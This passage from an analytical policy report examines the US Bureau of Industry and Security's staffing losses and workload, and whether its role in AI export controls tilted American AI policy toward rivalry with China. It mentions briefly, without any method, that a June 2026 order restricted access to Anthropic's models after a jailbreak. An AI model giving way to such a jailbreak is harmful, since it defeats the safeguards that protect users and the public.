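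Neither bill has become law. A stopgap act signed on September 2 holds agencies to their 2026 spending rates and generally bars new programs, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). It expires on December 11. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that lawmakers expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. The White House reportedly suggested March 31, halfway through the fiscal year. Until Congress passes a full budget or makes an exception, the bureau can fill its vacancies but has no money for the larger force.

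### Who has left

The bureau had 52 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024, so about 533 people worked there. Its staff has since fallen by 101, or 19 percent, according to federal personnel data in a Bloomberg story that TTNews carried in 2026. That implies a staff of roughly 430 in early 2026, about 200 fewer than its funded positions. The gap is partly due to the bureau having had only a few months to fill the jobs in its 2026 budget. It hoped to hire 100 people by July, roughly enough to reverse the decline.

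Most of the losses seem to have come outside enforcement. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees (about 40 people) had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. The supply-chain office lost about half of its roughly 85 staff. These figures count departures, while the 101 is a net change, so they can't be added together, but they suggest where the bureau shrank most.

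The licensing unit also lost much of its leadership. Ten of its 12 most senior jobs changed hands after the start of 2025, and some were held by three different people. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing left, as did two directors who oversaw tariff analysis. The unit had no permanent head, because the White House had withdrawn its nominee, and the acting head was due to move to another part of the department.

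The International Policy Office had no staff. The Biden administration had created it to handle export policy toward particular countries and work with allies on controls, including those on Russia.

A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked after Trump took office. This is probably true of some, and a new administration is entitled to expect its staff to carry out new policies. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, instead blamed the leadership's "baseless distrust" of career staff.

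Resistance to change explains only part of the decline. Pressure to shrink the federal workforce probably accounts for many of the bureau's losses, since they were close to the average for the Commerce Department. Senator Warren's July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites a GAO finding that the department as a whole lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. Nine of the senior officials who left the licensing unit had also been at the bureau for at least a decade, under presidents of both parties, so they had adapted to new policies before.

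### Tariffs, country agreements and AI models

The remaining staff have more kinds of work. Kessler testified that the bureau had started more than a dozen Section 232 tariff investigations. For each one, the bureau must study a whole industry, such as lumber or pharmaceuticals, within the 270 days the law allows. Easterling expects the program to expand into robotics, drones and the power grid. The budget request includes $20 million for this work, compared with $11.7 million for the 38 engineers. The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* also lists tariff investigations as a purpose of the increase.

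Export Administration handles both these investigations and licensing, so the two compete for managers and industry specialists. License applications are more likely to wait, because tariff investigations have legal deadlines and the president's attention, while the bureau faces little consequence for leaving an exporter's application pending.

Agreements with individual countries also take staff time. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the under secretary's duties during Trump's first term, praised Kessler for replacing national chip caps with confidential license terms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Someone has to negotiate separate terms with each government and then check that buyers follow them, and the office the bureau set up to deal with individual countries has no staff. The caps would also have been laborious to administer.

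The June order on Anthropic's models gave the bureau another subject to cover, but Kessler did not ask for AI model specialists in his July testimony. The 38 engineers he requested would assess controlled products and license requirements. Kessler said he expected industry-wide rules for frontier models. If the bureau writes them, it will need to hire model specialists or keep depending on CAISI's small staff.

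The November rule on remote access brings more conventional work. To review data centers' license applications, BIS staff will have to trace who owns the centers' customers, often through several countries.

### Old data systems and possible uses of AI

The bureau's separate data systems are one reason other departments have trouble seeing the files they need to review license applications. The bureau told GAO that it would help to transfer its documents automatically to the system those departments use and to create a single classified portal for everyone involved. The Defense Department runs the reviewing departments' system and would be responsible for changing it, so the bureau cannot fix the whole problem with its own money.

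The bureau has received little money to modernize its own technology. It requested $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin the work, less than 2 percent of its funding that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which supports the 2027 request, told Congress that modernization was long overdue. The increases for enforcement, engineers and tariffs leave only about $4 million of the requested $215 million for anything else. Some of the enforcement money may also go to data systems, since it comes to nearly $500,000 for each new position, far more than a salary.

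AI tools could do some of the routine work. Current models can compare names and addresses across thousands of shipping records and license files, which would help agents find a smuggler operating through several companies. They can also check a chip's datasheet against the limits in 3A090. Kessler did not mention using AI for such work in his testimony. A tool would miss connections between files it could not search together, so the bureau would get more from AI if it first connected its systems. An officer would still have to judge whether a buyer was telling the truth, and a political appointee might still have to approve the result.

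### Which shortage matters most

More agents would help most with checking what happens to chips after delivery. In 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation cited reports that the bureau had only two inspection officers for all of China. Kessler's 40 additional officials overseas could visit many more data centers, if host governments cooperated. But these officials could not speed up decisions about what to do with the evidence, such as the decision to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which came after a 17-month wait.

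The licensing figures are harder to interpret. BIS processed about 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023, and head count fell by 19 percent from 2024, so the number processed per employee hardly changed. One would expect this if a staff shortage were slowing the work. But the drop in new applications, the shutdown and the licensing pause early in 2025 also lowered the total, and more licensing officers would not have shortened the pause.

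Since 2025, BIS has therefore lacked policy direction more than staff in handling sales to China and additions to the Entity List. Trade negotiations have repeatedly changed the policy that staff are supposed to carry out, as they did with the affiliates rule. New agents and engineers would have to wait for the same political decisions as current staff.

For most other work, the scarcest resource is probably experienced rule-writers and licensing officers, and the budget request does least to address that shortage. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg that the staff cuts reduce the bureau's ability to anticipate the side effects of new controls. One such effect was the year of uncertainty about sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries after the bureau stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. No public evidence shows that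 the departures caused this, but experienced staff are expected to catch such problems.

Companies are also getting less advice on how to comply. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose, and Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) described a bureau that engages less with industry. Some companies will break rules they would have followed if someone had explained them, giving the overburdened agents more cases.

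The bureau has not published an analysis showing which shortage is worst. Its last bureau-wide workforce plan, prepared in 2016, estimated how often staff performed each task and how long it took. The plan was meant to guide budgets from 2018 to 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in the budget requests for those years. Officials couldn't say whether anyone had used it, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

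In March 2024 the bureau produced what it called a workload assessment, which identified a need for more enforcement staff and technical experts. GAO asked for the underlying analysis but did not receive the model used to produce the numbers. Bureau officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. Unpredictable funding makes a plan harder to follow, but a plan would help the bureau decide which jobs to protect when money is short. A contractor did a separate staffing study for the supply-chain office, which later lost about half its staff.

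In December 2025 the Commerce Department declined to respond further on GAO recommendations that included a new long-term plan. Four months later the bureau asked Congress for 448 more positions, slightly more than the number of people it then employed. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but he didn't estimate how many cases an agent can handle or how many engineers each group of agents needs.

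## Whether an export-control agency tilted AI policy toward rivalry with China

An export-control agency decides which countries, and which buyers in them, may receive American goods. With these tools, it might come to treat the dangers of AI as a question of who has the chips, and neglect accidents, misuse inside the United States and cooperation with rival governments. If so, giving the bureau so much of the government's AI work may have tilted American policy toward rivalry with China.

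The bureau's own AI rules tilt toward rivalry with China, partly because ECRA gives it no basis for controls that address accidents at American companies. Showing that the bureau changed AI policy as a whole is much harder, because that depends on what the government would have done with another agency in charge.

### The case for a tilt

Published critics mostly blame the government's reliance on export controls and say less about the agency that runs them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) come closest to making the full argument, in an essay that opens with the June order on Anthropic's models. They argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as they say China and European states do.

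Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* proposes tiers of control based on a system's risk and intended use, so that tools for medicine or disaster response could move more freely than models for military use or surveillance. The bureau's main test for a chip measures its speed, regardless of how the buyer plans to use it. The article also recommends that officials consult universities, startups and civil society as well as defense and intelligence agencies.

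Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, complained that the AI diffusion rule pressed other countries to choose between the United States and China (ITIF, 2025). He worried that this pressure would strengthen China's position in AI, so he shared the rule's aim but objected to its method.

In a 2018 paper, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder. The bureau has used such language to ask for money. Its 2025 budget testimony was titled "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race", according to the Department of Commerce's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* page, and the 2026 title also included "the AI Arms Race". In the 2026 testimony, Kessler discussed smuggling, tariffs and foreign software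 in cars, but not AI accidents or talks with China. That omission is weak evidence on its own, because he was asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee for more enforcement agents. The audience matters more, because that committee and the Senate Banking Committee oversee export controls, so the bureau's leaders spend much of their time in Congress answering questions about foreign buyers.

The best evidence for a tilt is the June 2026 order, in which the department reportedly responded to a jailbreak by restricting access to the models based on nationality. Officials who worried about misuse used the power they had, which applied only to foreigners.

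### Which came first

The White House was already aiming to beat China before it asked the bureau to do much about AI. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) listed four parts of a technology strategy: investing in research and industry, attracting skilled people, protecting American advantages and working with allies. He placed export controls under protecting American advantages, along with his call for the largest possible lead in technologies such as advanced chips.

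Sullivan gave the speech on September 16, three weeks before the October chip rule. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* quotes Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the bureau, calling it "a transformational document". According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the government had previously tried to deny China chips that were designed or likely to be used for military purposes, or whose sale would cost the United States its advantage in commercial technologies with possible military uses. Ambrose (2022), writing for the American Institute of Physics, called Sullivan an architect of the controls.

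The government had sent Nvidia its first letter about the A100 in late August, before Sullivan's speech, so he was partly explaining a decision already under way. The idea of a contest over AI is older. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. The American defense act of August 2018, which contained ECRA, also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 the commission urged the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, a less ambitious goal than Sullivan's.

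The rivalry also shaped policies that the bureau didn't run. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the rivalry as the "ballast" that made costly industrial policy politically possible. The CHIPS Act, which Sullivan valued at $52 billion, passed two months before the chip rule. FDD (2025), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that Xi Jinping's program follows Communist Party doctrine that predates the American controls.

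One passage in Sullivan's speech does support the critics. He said that the controls imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that they showed export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. The bureau had run those controls, and its apparent success therefore made the White House more willing to use export controls for a larger purpose.

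Some former officials also give the bureau more credit for the turn against China. In *Cordell Hull Testimony*, given to a congressional commission, Hull (2023) described a "profound shift" in export controls on China over about a decade and said the bureau, where he had served, led the way in implementing it. He credited the bureau with carrying out the shift, not with originating it. On timing alone, rivalry with China seems to have led to the bureau's involvement in AI, though the order of events doesn't rule out that the bureau later reinforced the focus on rivalry.

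### What the bureau said its rules were for

The bureau's stated purposes differ a good deal from one measure to the next.

| Measure | Main dangers the bureau cited | Covers accidents or misuse inside the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 2022 | Chinese weapons, military planning and human rights abuses | No |
| Reporting proposal, September 2024 | Unreliable or stolen models, dangerous capabilities, gaps in the defense industry | Yes |
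| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Diversion of chips, theft of model weights, models advancing faster than people understand them | Partly |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Chinese military use, shortages for American buyers | No |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Companies from rival countries training advanced models on rented chips | No |

Of these, the reporting proposal fits least well with the idea that the bureau cares only about foreigners. After spending two years trying to slow Chinese AI, the bureau wrote questions for American developers about their safety tests. Its authority to do so came from a presidential order and the Defense Production Act, and it stopped pursuing the answers once President Trump revoked the order.

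The bureau's legal powers therefore explain its focus better than its outlook does. It wrote mainly about foreign threats under ECRA, but it also asked about American models under the Defense Production Act. The November rule shows how narrow the bureau's aim can be without a second source of legal authority. In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the restrictions are meant to prevent companies from countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". The rule does not address a dangerous model that an American company trains on the same chips.

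Export-control tools can also serve safety aims, as Sastry and colleagues suggested in a 2024 paper on compute governance. The diffusion rule's staged release of model weights and the commitments Anthropic made in June 2026 are examples, but neither shows that export controls are well suited to safety. A staged release limits the harm that foreign thieves can do with a model but does not make the model safer at home, and commitments obtained by threatening a shutdown cover only the company threatened.

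### Tightening, relaxing and tightening again

The bureau has both tightened and loosened its chip controls, though one would expect steadily stricter rules if its own outlook drove policy. It tightened them in October 2023, December 2024, January 2025 and April 2025. It then licensed H20 sales to China in August 2025 and opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, before tightening again that November.

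Several of these shifts happened under one president, so a change of party does not explain them. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that soon after Trump's return, the White House had announced it would undo Biden's chip controls. By August 2026, a small group in the administration was drafting new ones. Lobbying, trade talks and the Megaspeed scandal all pushed policy toward tighter or looser controls under the same agency. The agency's staff and leaders also changed, but officials above them made the biggest decisions.

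These changes are good evidence that the White House decides how strict the controls are, but much weaker evidence of their purpose, because they all concerned how much computing power Chinese companies should get. Mollman, in *John Kennedy Jokes Bessent, Lutnick Could 'Stab Each Other'*, describes an administration divided over how to balance technology sales abroad against keeping sensitive AI capabilities from China. Lutnick and Bessent disagreed about how to stay ahead of China, not about accidents.

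Other parts of the government also used the language of rivalry. In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. The strategy listed presidential advisers as its authors, none of them from the bureau. The month before, Lutnick had renamed the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and told it to assess rival countries' AI systems as well as American ones. It soon published an unfavorable evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The biggest weakness in the case against the bureau is that CAISI, which has no export powers, also turned toward competition with China within months of a change in presidential policy.

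### Other possible homes

A different agency would have brought its own habits to the work.

| Possible home | Relevant powers | Main expertise | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Export licenses, industry surveys, penalties | Chips, export law, supply chains | Foreign threats and American industry's interests |
| NIST and CAISI | Almost none to compel companies | Model testing, technical standards | Keeping industry's cooperation |
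| Energy | Licensing of some nuclear technology transfers | Supercomputers, nuclear weapons, classified research | Weapons risks and its own laboratories |
| Defense | A say in export licenses, large contracts | Military uses of AI, intelligence | Military advantage |
| Treasury | Sanctions, investment screening | Ownership and finance | Foreign money and economic pressure |
| New regulator | Whatever Congress gave it | Would have to hire | Domestic accidents, possibly at the expense of speed |

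NIST and CAISI know the most about testing models but have the least power over the companies that build them. If Congress had given CAISI the power to demand answers, the center could have asked the questions in the reporting proposal without relying on a defense statute. But CAISI's earlier record on international cooperation is mixed. The international network of safety institutes that the Biden administration launched in November 2024 did not include China.

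The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it could judge some of the worst dangers better than the bureau can. It would probably be good at evaluating models that help people build weapons and less interested in a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The Defense Department has more direct reasons to see AI as a contest with China. It also buys AI systems and was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models, which would make it an awkward judge of their safety.

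Treasury's record suggests that it would have approached AI much as Commerce did. In Senate testimony, Kilcrease (2024), a former trade official who had also worked at the Commerce Department, discussed export controls alongside foreign investment screening, which Treasury leads. In January 2025 Treasury also began restricting American investment in some Chinese AI companies, using thresholds for training compute. That rule depends on where a company is from, much as the chip rules do. Treasury might have restricted Megaspeed sooner than Commerce, but it would hardly have spent more time on domestic AI accidents.

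A new regulator could define the problem differently. A 2026 Senate text on GovInfo defines an AI security risk as the potential to help someone build chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, to disrupt critical infrastructure, or to weaken people's ability to oversee AI systems. The definition covers every stage from development to release and does not depend on anyone's nationality. Under such a law, an agency could treat a dangerous model in California and one in Shanghai as the same problem.

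A separate agency could also be biased. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because they conflicted. Critics have blamed the resulting Nuclear Regulatory Commission for making reactors too slow and expensive to build. An AI safety regulator might likewise give too much weight to the accidents that Congress would blame it for. The best argument for what the government did in 2022 and 2023 is that the White House could use the bureau's existing staff, data and powers within months, whereas building a new agency takes years.

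### Proposals to take export controls away from Commerce

The proposals to move or weaken the bureau nearly all start from the complaint that it is too lenient with China.

A 2022 bill from a group including Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, would have given the bureau's licensing powers to the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews export applications. JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* reports that the bill attributed the bureau's failures to Commerce's conflicting duties to promote exports and protect security. According to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Considers Legislation to Shift Export Control Jurisdiction* (2022), supporters complained that the bureau had designated only 70 parties as military end users, though tens of thousands of Chinese entities might qualify.

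The bill would have sent 20 percent of the existing funding to the Pentagon office and barred the office from taking Commerce's senior executives. These terms would have kept out managers the sponsors distrusted, but they would also have lost much of the bureau's experience. A similar transfer now could do even more damage, because experienced rule-writers have become so scarce since 2025.

Other proposals would leave the bureau in place but reduce its control. In May 2025 a researcher suggested a coordinating body for sanctions, export controls and investment screening, co-led by a new senior State Department official, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Government Needs Economic Statecraft Revamp, House Panel Hears* (2025). In spring 2026 Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would let other agencies propose Entity List changes without going through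 the bureau and force the interagency committee to vote on them. Such a vote might have settled the Megaspeed question months earlier. Inside Trade's *House bill would allow agencies to sidestep BIS* (2026) links the bill to a long-standing view among some House Republicans that the bureau is too lenient.

On December 6, 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, suggested giving export-control enforcement to Treasury Secretary Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio because they "get it", according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator knifes Howard Lutnick with 'Titanic' jab* (2026). He said Commerce had been "leaking like a sieve". *Kennedy threatens to strip Lutnick of export controls over China chip scrutiny* (Carter, 2026) reports that Kennedy thought Lutnick's predecessor as commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had been tougher. That comparison weakens the case for a transfer. Raimondo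 ran the same department under the same law, which suggests that changing the secretary could solve the problem, if Kennedy is right about it.

The State Department already licenses weapons exports, so it would have some relevant experience. But ECRA gives most of the daily work to the commerce secretary, so a full transfer would probably need an act of Congress. Bessent has led trade talks with China and would face some of the same temptation to hold back a control to get a deal.

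Moving the export controls to the Pentagon or Treasury would address the suspicion that Commerce puts chip sales before security. It would not address the opposite concern, that the government worries too much about China and too little about accidents, because it would probably strengthen the focus on foreign threats.

### Beijing's response and talks on AI safety

Chinese officials have consistently described the controls as an attempt to hold China back. The day after the October 2022 rule, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", and in December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. In October 2023 Xi announced an international initiative on AI governance that endorsed safety testing and condemned technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. Beijing thus formally treats access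 to technology as part of AI governance, while Washington has tried to keep the two separate.

China has also answered with controls of its own. In Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, the analyst Paul Triolo describes how Beijing's limits on rare earths and other critical minerals gave both sides leverage over each other. He would keep export controls but define them more clearly and adjust their thresholds as the industry changes. An analysis from Fudan University treats the bureau's chip-licensing draft of March 2026 as a useful guide to American policy, even though it was withdrawn.

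It is plausible that all this made Chinese officials less willing to discuss safety. If Washington says that advanced AI is dangerous while trying to keep China from building it, Beijing has reason to suspect that the safety argument is a pretext. The dates, however, don't support the idea that the controls prevented talks:

- In November 2023, two weeks after the bureau tightened the chip rule, China signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit. Later that month Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI.
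- In May 2024 the two governments held those talks in Geneva. The Chinese side used part of the meeting to protest American restrictions on its AI industry.
- In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory about two weeks later.

The governments held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office. The controls may have been one reason, since they gave the Chinese delegation a grievance and the Americans were willing to offer little in response. But other disputes disrupted dialogue more visibly. China suspended several channels of dialogue in August 2022 over Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, before any of the chip controls, and suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Since Beijing was willing to cancel meetings in protest,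 its decision to attend the Geneva talks despite the chip rules is significant.

Tarun Chhabra, the White House official who had argued for wider controls on chipmaking, helped lead the American delegation in Geneva. His role can support either view. The government evidently thought one person could pursue both rivalry and safety, but Chinese negotiators were asked to discuss common dangers with someone who had worked to restrict their country's technology.

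Some officials hope to trade the controls for concessions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that they would win much, and argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, for reasons beyond smuggling. The United States did bargain with chip licenses in 2025, but Lutnick connected the H20 decision to rare-earth magnets, not to safety commitments.

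### What no one can observe

The bureau's effect on AI policy can't be measured directly, because no one can observe the same presidents, Congress and rivalry with China with another agency in charge from 2022. A White House that wanted the largest possible lead would probably still have found some way to restrict chips. It might also have built a stronger system for preventing accidents, but that is much less certain. The easy availability of export controls may have relieved the pressure on Congress to pass a law about AI itself, but there is no record of why no one wrote such a law.

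Britain offers a partial comparison. It set up its AI Safety Institute in its science ministry in 2023, without export-control duties, and the institute concentrated on testing models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Officials made this shift without an export-control agency in charge, though they still focused on what models can do. But Britain designs few of the chips that China wants to buy, so its government never faced the choice that the American one did.
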